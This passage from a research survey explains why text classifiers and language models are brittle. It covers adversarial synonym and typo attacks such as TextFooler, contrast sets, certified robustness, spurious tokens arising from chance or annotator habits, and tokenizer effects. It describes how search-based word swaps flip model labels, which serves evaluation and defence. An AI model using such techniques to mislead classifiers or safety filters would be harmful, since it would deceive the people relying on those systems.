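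A third team, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), had people filter the edits. Their test set, *Adversarial GLUE*, was built from 14 kinds of attack and other difficult examples. For the automatic attacks on words and sentence structure, they kept an edited text only if at least four of five annotators agreed on a label that matched the original. They say that around 90 percent of the edits changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but their breakdown doesn't support this. Of every 100 successful TextFooler edits to film reviews, the team discarded about 64 because they failed to fool two other models, and 11 because they changed too many words. Annotators saw the remaining 25 and rejected about 16 (63 percent). By the same calculation, they rejected only 22 percent of the edits from TextBugger, an attack that uses typos.

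### The brittleness that remains

With strict filters, the search still found an edit that changed the label for 5 to 15 percent of the texts BERT had classified correctly. In one of them, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" turned a negative label positive. Some of these failures probably arise because a word happened to appear more often with one label in the training data.

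The 5 to 15 percent could be too low, because strict filters also reject good synonyms, or too high, because they let through many grammatical errors. Chiang and Lee found that a word's embedding tends to be closer to those of its other forms, such as "recommends" for "recommend", than to those of its true synonyms. The grammar checker misses many of the resulting mistakes. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, the checker reported an average of 0.97 errors.

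The annotators' judgements give a higher estimate. TextFooler initially succeeded on 95 percent of the film reviews in *Adversarial GLUE*. If annotators had rejected 63 percent of those edits, as they did with the ones they saw, about 35 percent of the reviews would still have had a valid damaging edit. This estimate is rough because the edits they saw had already passed two other filters. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes reporting a similar "real" attack success rate, which counts only edits people judge to have kept the meaning.

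Several models share some of the remaining weaknesses. Wang, Xu and colleagues did not use DeBERTa to find their edits, yet it averaged 65 percent on the TextFooler examples that passed every check, compared with about 93 percent on ordinary examples. The team had selected edits that fooled several models, so this doesn't show how common shared weaknesses are.

Retraining helped much less than it did against Ribeiro and colleagues' replacement rules. Jin and colleagues added edited film reviews to BERT's training data, and its accuracy under a new attack rose only from 11.5 to 18.7 percent. Morris and colleagues tried the same with 7,382 edited sentences and found no significant improvement. Training can cover a few rules with examples of each, but several thousand sentences contain only a tiny share of the possible word swaps.

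### No agreed distance between sentences

Adding a single "not" can reverse the right answer, so an attack on text can't rely on small edits to preserve meaning. It needs a way to check whether the meaning has changed, and that check is usually another model with weaknesses of its own.

Chiang and Lee tested the sentence encoder that TextFooler uses as a filter. Replacing words with their opposites lowered the similarity score no more than replacing them with synonyms. Even with ten words replaced by random common words, the score stayed at roughly 0.80 or more, while many attacks use a cutoff of about 0.85 or lower. The search selects sentences that both change the classifier's label and pass the filter, so its results include the filter's mistakes as well as the classifier's.

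Even a perfect check that a swap preserves meaning would not always show that the correct answer stayed the same. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies passages as modern or Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer.

### Changes that a model should notice

A model can also fail by giving the same answer when the right answer has changed. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) tested for this on ten datasets. Experts made small changes to test examples, usually to change the correct answer. For instance, the statement that school uniforms emphasise social divisions counts against the claim that pupils should wear uniforms, but supports the claim that schools should ban them. The experts did this without looking at a model's answers, to avoid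 targeting one model's quirks.

The edited versions of an example form its contrast set. Formally, this is a sample of inputs within some distance ε of the original, with their correct labels, but the researchers relied on the experts to judge what counted as close. Besides accuracy, they measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right.

| Score (percent) | IMDb sentiment | For or against a claim | Finding who a text refers to |
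|---|---|---|---|
| Model, original examples | 93.8 | 90.3 | 70.5 |
| Model, edited examples | 84.2 | 85.7 | 55.4 |
| Model, consistency | 77.8 | 78.8 | 29.9 |
| People, original examples | 94.3 | 91.5 | 95.2 |
| People, edited examples | 93.9 | 90.3 | 88.4 |

People's scores fell less than the models' on all three tasks, so the edited examples were not simply much harder. One of the worst results came from a program that analyses grammar. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The program got both versions right for only 17.3 percent of such pairs. It seems to have relied mostly on the words before the phrase and ignored the words inside it that determine the answer.

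Wang and colleagues, in their survey of robustness, recommend using both kinds of test, since each catches failures that the other misses. How often the answer ought to change depends on the task. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, offer a way to measure this. Let f give the correct label of a text x as 1 or −1, and let P be a set of positions in the text. The sensitivity of the label to the words at those positions is

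s(f, x, P) = Var(f(X) | X ∈ x^⊕P)

This is the variance of the label when the words at P vary and the others stay fixed. Suppose half the likely replacements for "good" in "The film was good" are favourable and half are not. The label is then 1 or −1 equally often, so its variance is 1. Replacing "film" with "book" or "meal" keeps the label at 1, so the variance at that position is 0.

To measure a whole text, the researchers divide it into groups of words so that the groups' total sensitivity is as large as possible, and they call this total block sensitivity. They use groups because changing one adjective in "a dull, tedious film" still leaves a negative review, while changing both can make it positive. The total for "The film was good" is about 1. If the task is to say whether ten random binary digits contain an even number of ones, the total is 10, because changing any digit changes the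 answer. Comparing a model's sensitivity with the task's shows whether the model is brittle, changing its output where the correct label stays the same, or inattentive, giving the same output where the label changes.

### The case against invariance to nearby words

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that research on text took over a definition of robustness that suits images. It represents a text by its embeddings x and requires

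f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

Almost all of these points match no word, so a model might give a wrong answer at a point that no text can produce. Researchers then could not prove the model robust, even if it handled every real word nearby correctly.

Considering only real words removes this problem but leaves others. Embeddings reflect the contexts in which words occur, so "good" and "bad" can have similar embeddings, and a model that has to treat them alike cannot judge sentiment. A model may also handle every synonym swap in "the movie was good" and still fail on "an enjoyable thriller", which has a different structure.

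They propose testing a model on whole linguistic rules, such as negation. If its usual performance is p and its performance on the texts a rule generates is p′, they require the average of p′ to be at least p − τ, where τ is a small allowance. A rule may change the correct answer, and the model must then give the new one. The drawback is that someone has to supply the correct answers for the new texts, so they built their tests from templates.

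Their point about "good" and "bad" applies less to the adjusted embeddings that TextFooler uses. Chiang and Lee found that similarity between those embeddings separated true synonyms from opposites with a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.63 at separating true synonyms from synonyms for a different sense of the word.

### Guarantees for every combination of synonyms

A search that finds no damaging edit may have missed one. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used interval bound propagation to cover every combination of allowed swaps at once. Suppose a word and its two permitted synonyms have the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 at one coordinate of their embeddings. The method replaces these values with the interval from 0.2 to 0.5. If the next layer computes 2a − b, with a between 0.2 and 0.5 and b between 0.1 and 0.3,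 the result must lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

Repeating this for each layer gives an upper limit on the model's loss, the measure of error used in training. The researchers trained models to lower that limit. If the final intervals rule out every label but the correct one, no combination of the listed synonyms can change the answer. The calculation carries only a lower and an upper bound through the network, so it avoids running the 6^20 versions of a 20-word sentence one by one.

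However, the bounds can be much too wide. For example, if a layer computes a − a, the answer is always 0, but treating the two terms separately gives an interval from −0.3 to 0.3. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers and become too loose to use with BERT. The paper's own method guaranteed correct answers for 76 percent of IMDb reviews and 91 percent of Yelp reviews. Another method, SAFER, added some robustness but lowered accuracy on unedited texts from 96 to 82 percent.

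A guarantee that synonym swaps won't change a model's answer depends on the list of synonyms. If the list allows "urge" in place of "recommend", training pushes the model to ignore a real difference in meaning. If the list leaves out a good synonym, the guarantee doesn't cover swaps that use it.

### Synonyms and newer models

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded. They had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, replace words with synonyms, without searching for edits that caused errors. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by an average of 7.72 percentage points. Changes to sentence structure, such as turning active sentences into passive ones, lowered accuracy by only 1.64 points. The researchers conclude that models depend more on particular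 words than on an understanding of grammar.

One of the study's own examples gives a reason to doubt that the meaning survived. The question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". These are names of theories, and the new versions could confuse a student who knew the originals. The researchers instructed Llama to preserve technical terms, but it evidently did not always do so. Annotators checked samples of the edits in Brittlebench, whereas this study relied on instructions and templates to protect the meaning.

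Larger models tended to lose more points on MMLU, which the researchers take as a sign that they can be less robust. But larger models also started with higher scores. The largest Qwen3 model lost 9.4 of its 85.5 points (11 percent), and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B lost 7.0 of its 58.0 (12 percent). The edits could have spoiled about a ninth of the questions for every model, or the models could all share a weakness.

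On SQuAD, where a model finds the answer to a question in a passage, the researchers kept the correct answer in the passage word for word. Synonyms then lowered the average score by 3.38 points, and changes to sentence structure lowered it by 2.72. Damaged technical terms and answer options may therefore explain much of the far larger gap on MMLU.

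## Misleading words in training data: chance and biased collection

Ribeiro and colleagues' sentiment model may have treated "movie" and "film" differently because "film" appeared more often in favourable training reviews. Researchers call a word a spurious token if it is correlated with one label in the training data although its meaning is unrelated to it.

Such an association can arise by chance, because a word that occurs only a few times may happen to appear mostly in favourable reviews. It can also come from the habits of the people who produced the training data. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces chance associations, but not those that come from habits.

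### Searched synonyms in reviews, news and spam

Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) developed the explanation based on chance in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*. They trained classifiers to detect negative Yelp reviews, fake news and spam, then searched for synonyms that changed the classifiers' labels. At each step, the search tried every permitted one-word swap and kept the one that pushed the classifier furthest toward the wrong label. As with TextFooler, a substitute needed to have a similar embedding to the original word and be the same part of speech. For reviews and news, a language model also had to rate the edited text about as probable as the original.

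The table shows results for an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word, and for Naive Bayes, a much simpler classifier that adds up a score for each word.

| Accuracy (percent) | Unedited | Random edits | Searched edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, LSTM | 94.7 | 94.5 | 33.2 |
| Yelp reviews, Naive Bayes | 88.0 | 86.8 | 44.5 |
| News, LSTM | 93.1 | 94.6 | 30.0 |
| News, Naive Bayes | 90.7 | 84.0 | 51.0 |
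| Spam, LSTM | 99.1 | 98.6 | 39.8 |
| Spam, Naive Bayes | 97.1 | 97.7 | 15.1 |

The searched edits changed about 10 percent of the words. Some of them damaged the meaning, as TextFooler's did. In one review, the "second worst" Thai food became the "second largest", and "chewy" meat became "succulent". Human judges compared 500 edited Yelp reviews with the originals and rated only 57 percent of the pairs 4 or 5 out of 5 for similarity. But in a separate sample of 100, people identified the sentiment of 87 percent of the edited reviews, compared with 93 percent of the originals. Damaged reviews therefore can't account for most of the LSTM's fall to 33.2 percent.

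### How chance makes a word misleading

Suppose that reviewers in general use "definitely" equally often in positive and negative reviews. In any one collection of reviews, the split will rarely be exactly even. Kuleshov and colleagues measure the imbalance as

δ = log(q₁ / q₀)

where q₁ is the word's share of all the words in the positive training texts, and q₀ is its share in the negative ones. They call the word spurious if δ is above a threshold γ. With γ = 0.5, the word has to be at least 1.65 times as common in the positive texts, because e^0.5 is about 1.65.

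If the word's true frequency is p in both classes, δ averages zero over many possible training sets. The log of a frequency estimated from N words has a variance of about (1/N)(1/p − 1), and the variances for the two classes add up. With D training words split evenly between the classes, N is D/2 and the total variance is (4/D)(1/p − 1). The published result uses a quarter of this,

σ² = (1/D)(1/p − 1)

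which makes it a cautious lower bound. If δ is roughly normally distributed, it exceeds γ with a probability of at least 1 − Φ(γ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For V uninformative words, each with a frequency of at most p, the expected number of spurious tokens is therefore at least

V(1 − Φ(γ/σ))

With 50,000 such words, a million words of training data, p = 10^−5 and γ = 0.5, σ² is about 0.1, σ is 0.316 and γ/σ is 1.58. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.58 about 5.7 percent of the time, which gives about 2,850 spurious tokens. Using the full variance gives about 10,700. Chance can produce this many because each word should appear only about ten times. The probability that at least seven of ten occurrences fall in positive texts is the same as that of getting at least seven heads in ten coin tosses, which is 17 percent.

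With 100 million training words, σ falls to 0.0316. The threshold is then almost 16 standard deviations from zero, and practically none of these words will be spurious. But a word with a frequency of 10^−7 now occurs about ten times, and its σ is again 0.316. Since σ depends almost entirely on D × p, the word's expected number of occurrences, more data shifts the problem to rarer words. Most users will notice an improvement because ordinary texts seldom contain these words, but a search can still insert them.

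### Ten chosen swaps and ten random ones

Kuleshov and colleagues also calculated how easily synonym swaps can flip a label. For each uninformative word, the attacker picks the synonym that most favours the wrong label. The attack succeeds if enough words have synonyms that shift the prediction far enough, in total, to outweigh the words that really indicate the correct label. This is easier when each word has more synonyms and more swaps are permitted, and harder when the real evidence is strong.

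Suppose a positive review contains five informative words, each twice as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. Each adds log 2, or about 0.7, to the score, so the positive label leads by 3.5, which corresponds to 97 percent confidence. An attacker with ten swaps needs each to shift the score by 0.35 on average. With σ = 0.316 as before, the effect of swapping one uninformative word for another has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.316, or about 0.45. A random synonym shifts the score at least 0.35 toward negative 22 percent of the time, and the best of five does so about 70 percent of the time. If 30 words in the review have five suitable synonyms each, about 21 of them will have a synonym that shifts the score enough, and the attacker needs only ten.

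Ten swaps picked at random mostly cancel out, so they flip the label less than 1 percent of the time in this example, or 11 percent with the full variance. The calculation therefore matches the pattern in the table, where random edits do little damage and edits found by search do a great deal. An attacker who could add any words, regardless of meaning, would need only about three to flip the label.

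### Whether the models use these words

The calculation assumes that a spurious token raises the model's score for the wrong label. This is true by construction for Naive Bayes, which adds up the log-frequencies of a text's words in each class, so adding a spurious token moves the score by exactly δ. But a neural network may weight the same word differently depending on the words around it. Kuleshov and colleagues showed that word swaps found by search fool neural networks, but did not check whether the substitutes had lopsided counts.

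An edit that exploits lopsided word counts should also fool Naive Bayes, which relies on those counts. Yet in the paper's own results, Naive Bayes correctly classified 81.1 percent of the Yelp reviews edited to fool the LSTM, not far below its 86.8 percent after random edits. Some of the edits may have pushed Naive Bayes toward the wrong label without changing its answer, but word counts still seem to explain only part of the LSTM's failures.

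The Yelp training data contained 560,000 reviews, which would be 56 million words at 100 words each. A word with a frequency of 10^−5 would occur about 560 times, too often for chance to produce an imbalance of 0.5. The news classifiers were trained on 5,300 articles, about a hundredth as many texts, but the LSTM did almost equally badly on both tasks. If chance alone were responsible, the news model should have been much more vulnerable, although the tasks also differ in other ways, including the length of the texts.

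Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that a substitute word may be associated with a label for other reasons. It may have a second meaning, as "awfully" does in "awfully great" and "awfully bad", or reflect a real pattern in the texts that nobody has noticed. In one of their edited reviews, "great" became "fantastic", which is presumably a stronger sign of a happy customer however much data is collected.

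Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, examined how often substitute words occur in training data. They used several attacks to replace words in IMDb film reviews and tested RoBERTa on the edited reviews. The PWWS attack typically replaced words that occurred about 1,000 times in the training data with words that occurred about 150 times, not counting substitutes that never occurred there. This fits the prediction that the problem words are among the rarer ones.

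Rarity alone, however, did little damage. When the researchers picked both the words and their synonyms at random, the substitutes were even rarer, but RoBERTa's accuracy fell only from 93.4 to 87.3 percent. When they picked the words at random but chose the most damaging synonym for each, accuracy fell to 41.5 percent, although these substitutes were about equally rare. The damage came from choosing the particular rare words that pushed the model toward the wrong answer, as the theory of spurious tokens implies. Replacing the rare words in the edited reviews with more common synonyms brought accuracy back to 85.9 percent.

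These results would look much the same if RoBERTa had unreliable embeddings for rare words, whatever their counts under each label. The calculation also leaves out the large amount of unlabelled text RoBERTa learned from before it saw any film reviews. Finally, the theory depends on words being associated with fixed labels. A reading-comprehension model picks its answer from the passage, so the theory doesn't readily explain why a doubled question mark changed the answer about the Rhine.

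### A test on genes

Kuleshov and colleagues also tried their search on DNA, where chance should play almost no part. Cells read the protein-coding parts of a gene, called exons, in groups of three letters called codons. The 64 codons encode only 20 amino acids, so most amino acids have several synonymous codons. Swapping one for another changes the DNA but not the protein, so it is a cleaner edit than almost any swap of English words.

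The researchers trained models to tell real mouse exons from fakes, using 100,000 sequences of up to 400 letters. They made the fakes by randomly changing half the letters in real exons. The search then swapped synonymous codons.

| Accuracy (percent) | Unedited | Searched edits |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 94.6 | 8.9 |
| Convolutional network | 90.8 | 8.0 |
| Naive Bayes | 88.5 | 8.7 |

If the average sequence had 150 letters, then the training data contained 5 million codons and a typical codon occurred about 78,000 times. Even with the full variance, its δ would have a standard deviation of about 0.007, so an imbalance of 0.5 would be about 70 standard deviations from zero. Naive Bayes used the counts of all 256 possible four-letter strings instead of codons. With so few features, chance can't explain its failure either.

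A more likely explanation is that real exons and fakes use different codons. *Well-characterized sequence features of eukaryote genomes* describes uneven codon use as the most widely used measure of its kind for telling coding from non-coding DNA. Leucine, for instance, has six codons, so each would account for 17 percent of leucines if all were used equally. According to *Comparisons of the M1 genome segments and encoded μ2 proteins*, the leucine codon UUA accounts for only 6 percent in mouse genes. Randomly changing letters tends to even out such differences. A high share of UUA is therefore real evidence that a sequence is a fake, and the search can create that evidence by replacing more common leucine codons with UUA.

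The protein stays the same, but information relevant to the label changes, as in Morris and colleagues' example of "why" and "wherefore". Some of the models' errors on DNA are therefore reasonable responses to changed evidence.

The models also failed to use stop codons, which were better evidence. Three of the 64 codons are stop codons, which mark the end of a protein, and random changes scatter them through a sequence. A run of 50 completely random codons has a 91 percent chance of containing at least one. The chance is lower when only half the letters change, but many of the fakes should still have contained a stop codon in the wrong place. *Universal Features for the Classification of Coding and Non-coding DNA Sequences* (Carels, Vidal and Frías, 2009) includes the distribution of stop codons among the features that separate coding from non-coding DNA. Synonymous swaps never add or remove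 a stop codon, so a model that used stop codons would have been hard to fool, provided it could identify where each codon began.

Part of the weakness may also come from how networks respond to small changes in their embeddings, which researchers have studied more closely with images. When Kuleshov and colleagues trained the LSTM on slightly altered embeddings, its accuracy on edits found by search rose from 8.9 to 33.9 percent.

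### Habits of the people who write the examples

Misleading associations are easier to trace in SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs used in the TextFooler experiments. According to *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), SNLI's creators showed crowd workers the caption of a photo and asked for three more captions: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. SNLI's three labels correspond to these three kinds of caption.

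Workers developed habits when writing captions, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) gives examples. An easy way for them to write a false caption was to deny the original, so "A boy in a large pool" led to "Nobody is in a pool". For a true caption, they could make the original vaguer, turning a dog in a field into "An animal is outside". For a caption that might be true, they added a purpose, such as practising for a race. The photos mostly show people doing things, so saying that someone is asleep usually contradicts the original caption.

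| Wording in the new caption | Usual label | Share with that label (percent) | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody is | false | 100 | 1,784 |
| is sleeping | false | 86 | 3,737 |
| a cat | false | 85 | 1,718 |
| tall | might be true | 85 | 418 |
| vacation | might be true | 94 | 141 |
| Humans | true | 95 | 128 |

The first three rows come from Román Jaimes's count of the whole training set, and the others come from a sample Proebsting and Poliak used, which covers about a quarter of it. With three equally common labels, an uninformative word would have a share of 33 percent.

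These habits make it possible to guess the label without reading the original caption. Román Jaimes trained a small model on the new captions alone, and it was right 61.6 percent of the time. Without these clues, it should have been right about 33 percent of the time, because the task is to compare two sentences and it saw only one. A model that saw both sentences was right 89.4 percent of the time.

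### A bias that more data does not remove

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, worked out how such habits affect word counts. They start from a strong assumption. In a task that tests understanding of language, no single word should reveal anything about the label. "Amazing", for example, can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader has to consider the rest of the text. With two labels, this means that

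p(y | x) = 1/2

for every word x and label y. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem.

They then imagine a person who thinks up examples that meet the condition but throws some away. Whenever an example contains the word x and has label 0, the person rejects it with probability r and starts again. Of the examples with x that the person thinks up, half have label 1, and the person keeps them all. The other half have label 0, and the person keeps a share 1 − r of those. Among the examples that remain, the share with label 1 is

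p(y = 1 | x) = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1 / (2 − r)

Suppose r is 0.1 and the person thinks up 1,000 examples with the word. All 500 with label 1 are kept, along with 450 of those with label 0, so 500 of the remaining 950 examples, or 52.6 percent, have label 1. At r = 0.5 the share is 66.7 percent, and at r = 1 it is 100 percent, as with "nobody is". The researchers use the rejections as a simple model of the outcome, not as a claim about how people actually write.

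The formula contains no term for the size of the dataset. In a sample with n occurrences of the word, the observed share varies around μ = 1/(2 − r) with variance μ(1 − μ)/n. (The paper's formula appears to square one factor too many, but its statistical test uses the correct variance.) The test compares the observed share p̂ with one half:

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n)

| Occurrences of a word with r = 0.1 | Likely range of observed share (percent) | Expected z |
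|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43–63 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 49–56 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 52–54 | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 52.3–52.9 | 16.6 |

This bias would be indistinguishable from chance in 100 occurrences but unmistakable in 10,000, even though its size is the same. A bias with r of about 0.4 or more would also exceed Kuleshov and colleagues' threshold of γ = 0.5, and collecting more data from the same source would not bring it below that threshold.

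Gardner and colleagues applied the test to the 28,000 different words in SNLI, adjusting it for three labels. They used a strict threshold because, among so many words, some will look unusual by luck. Very many words still exceeded it. Besides "nobody", they included ordinary words such as "for" and "to", which are only slightly associated with the label "might be true" but occur so often that luck can't explain the association. A random sample of about a quarter of the data contained many fewer detectable cases, as expected from the table, but this doesn't mean that the sample was less biased.

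### What the models learned from SNLI

Gardner and colleagues tested whether models pick up these associations by giving them single words with no context. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores to the 50 with the lowest. A model trained on SNLI gave "true" an average probability 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words. The difference was 12.5 points for "false" and 7.9 for "might be true". On RTE, a similar task with about a hundredth as much training data, the difference for "true" was only 2.2 points.

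The researchers admit that a single word with nothing to compare it to is a strange input, and a model may rely less on the word in a full sentence. *No More Distractions* (Chen, 2024) used ordinary SNLI test pairs instead. The table shows a small model's accuracy when a word appeared with its usual label and with a different one.

| Accuracy (percent) | Usual label is correct | Another label is correct |
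|---|---|---|
| friends | 96 | 71 |
| outdoors | 98 | 83 |
| alone | 100 | 85 |
| sleeping | 98 | 85 |

The pattern suggests that the model relies on these words in full sentences too. But a pair in which "sleeping" does not signal a contradiction may be harder for other reasons, so the gaps could be larger than the effect of the word itself. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one of the model's "errors", the caption describes a group of people playing a game on a living-room floor, and the new sentence describes friends playing on an Xbox while others wait. The official label is "false", but the model's answer, "might be true", seems at least as good.

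None of this directly measures brittleness. A misleading word makes a model change its answer after a meaning-preserving edit only if the original and new wordings are associated with different answers in the training data. "Sleeping" and "asleep" are both strongly associated with "false" in SNLI, so swapping them should have little effect, even though the model's use of either word is suspect.

### When the association is legitimate

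In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects that Gardner and colleagues' definition covers too many words. In reviews where "the pizza was amazing" is a typical sentence, both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive labels. Some diners may dislike pizza, but hardly any would use "amazing" as a complaint. The sentence stays favourable if "pizza" is changed to "movie", but not if "amazing" is changed to "greasy".

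Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show that a single word can hardly avoid carrying information. Suppose that positive and negative reviews are equally common, and that reviewers of both kinds phrase 10 percent of their judgements as negations, such as "isn't disappointing" or "wasn't delicious". Then 90 percent of favourable adjectives occur in positive reviews, even if the reviews were collected without bias. That share would fall to 50 percent only if reviewers negated half of their adjectives. A realistic grammar would have to meet many such conditions at once, so words that carry no information by themselves are "vanishingly rare".

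A word can also affect the correct label without predicting it on its own. If reviewers negated half of their adjectives, neither "not" nor "delicious" alone would predict the label, yet changing either would reverse it. Word counts therefore can't settle which associations are spurious without knowledge of which words should affect the answer. Eisenstein recommends focusing on words that correlate with a label even though changing them would not change the correct answer. "Movie" and "film" are such words, and meaning-preserving edits test whether a model relies on words like these.

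Gardner and colleagues anticipate this objection and partly answer it. They agree that a system built to classify film reviews should use the word "amazing". Their condition is meant for testing whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment, and a model that relies on one word has not shown that understanding. This defence is fair for test data but less convincing for training data, where applying the condition would mean treating useful evidence as a fault.

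Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to separate words a model should ignore from words it needs to interpret in context. A word's probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if another suitable word replaced it. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. "Not" often scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, so a model has to use it together with the words around it. Removing information about such necessary words from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance.

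### Balancing the data

If misleading counts cause the errors, changing the counts should reduce them. Chen repeated training examples in which ten of the most biased words appeared with an unusual label. For "outdoors", accuracy rose from 83 to 91 percent on pairs with an unusual label but fell from 98 to 91 percent on pairs with the usual label. For "friends", the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of pairs narrowed only slightly. Overall accuracy rose from 89.1 to 89.7 percent.

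Another method is to edit existing examples by hand and give them new labels. Gardner and colleagues show that the result depends on how often the edits change the label. Suppose a word goes with positive labels 60 percent of the time and stays in the text while an editor changes something else. If the edit changes the label with probability s, regardless of which words are present, the word's new share of positive labels is

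0.6(1 − s) + 0.4s

The share equals 50 percent only when s, the fraction of edits that change the label, is one half. If every edit changes the label, the share becomes 40 percent and the bias reverses. Both outcomes occurred in the hand-edited contrast sets from 2020. For a set of yes/no questions, the median s for a word was 0.43, and almost all the biases disappeared from the edited questions. For IMDb reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews were as biased as the originals.

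The same arithmetic may explain why Ribeiro and colleagues' repair worked so well on the rules it included. Suppose "film" occurs in 600 positive and 400 negative reviews, and "movie" in 400 positive and 600 negative ones. Adding a copy of every review with the two words swapped puts each word in 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, so neither is biased. But the copies keep their labels, which makes s zero for every other word in them, and those words remain as biased as before. This kind of repair would not extend to other synonyms.

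Balancing how often each word appears with each label may not be enough to stop a model from learning misleading associations. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set is balanced. A model can still memorise the pairs, and if it learns that "very good" is positive, it may get "not very good" wrong. Balancing pairs of words leaves the same problem with groups of three, and balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text leaves nothing to learn from. Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some associations are worth keeping, because readers need default assumptions when a text doesn't give the whole context, such as that people are happy to receive a gift.

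### Machine-written examples and sentence patterns

Developers now often have language models write training examples, but the wording of these examples can give away the label even more often than the wording of hurried crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all since superseded, the instructions that the SNLI workers had received. They then trained BERT on the new captions without the originals. BERT guessed the label correctly 86 to 96 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for captions written by people. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, usually to contradict a caption. A single model repeats its own habits, without the variety that makes the habits of thousands of workers partly cancel out. The researchers studied unfiltered output, and careful developers would remove some of the repetition.

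Models can also form misleading associations with the grammatical pattern of a whole sentence. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo 2 models on facts from several subject areas, using a different grammatical pattern for each kind of fact. The patterns were interchangeable in meaning. For example, one stated that two things had "a fundamental association" and another that they shared "an established relationship". The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94 percent of the facts correctly when they appeared in the pattern it had learned for them, but only 40 percent when they appeared in a pattern it had learned for another subject. It also scored 93 percent when the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced important words with their opposites, so it seems to have relied more on the pattern than on the meaning.

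Here the researchers had built a perfect link between pattern and subject into the training data. Links in ordinary data are weaker, and the effect on models without this special training was less consistent. When OLMo 2 7B classified the sentiment of tweets, its accuracy was 85 percent with synonyms in the task's usual instruction pattern and 48 percent with synonyms in a pattern from another task. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33 percent with either pattern. On sentence pairs derived from SNLI, OLMo fell from 61 to 46 percent and Llama only from 84 to 81.

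## Typos and how tokenizers break words apart

The tokenizer is a better starting point than misleading word counts for explaining the damage typos do. It may cut a misspelled word such as "lnaguage" into pieces that have little in common with the original. Word counts are a poor explanation because a typo usually produces a string too rare to have become associated with any label.

Researchers measured how much typos hurt language models' performance before they explained why. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) recounts how Belinkov and Bisk tested translation systems in 2018 with scrambled letters, swapped letters and keyboard typos. The systems lost tens of points on BLEU, a 100-point score for how closely a translation matches a human one. In 2019, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton studied single-character edits that mislead BERT, and put a word-recognition program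 in front of the classifier to correct the misspellings.

### What one wrong letter does to a word

Many language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters and finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur most often in a large collection of text. It joins them into a new token and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rarer strings stay in several pieces.

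Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, use a toy vocabulary that contains the 26 letters and the tokens "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". Suppose someone hits P instead of the neighbouring O and types "revplution". No token matches the whole word any more, so the tokenizer falls back on smaller ones:

| Text | Tokens | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
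| revolution | revolution | 1 |
| revplution | re, v, p, l, ution | 5 |

The Levenshtein distance between the two versions is 1 in characters but 5 in tokens, since turning one token list into the other takes one replacement and four insertions. Deleting the word would change only one token. The model receives five embeddings learned mostly from other words in place of the one it learned for "revolution". It must then infer the intended word from these pieces and the surrounding text.

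A missing space can have the same effect. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"). Without the space, the Llama 3.2 tokenizer splits it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", where "ns" contains the end of one word and the start of the next. A common typo can do less damage than an unusual one. So many people mistype "the" as "teh" that a tokenizer built from web pages may well have a single token for "teh".

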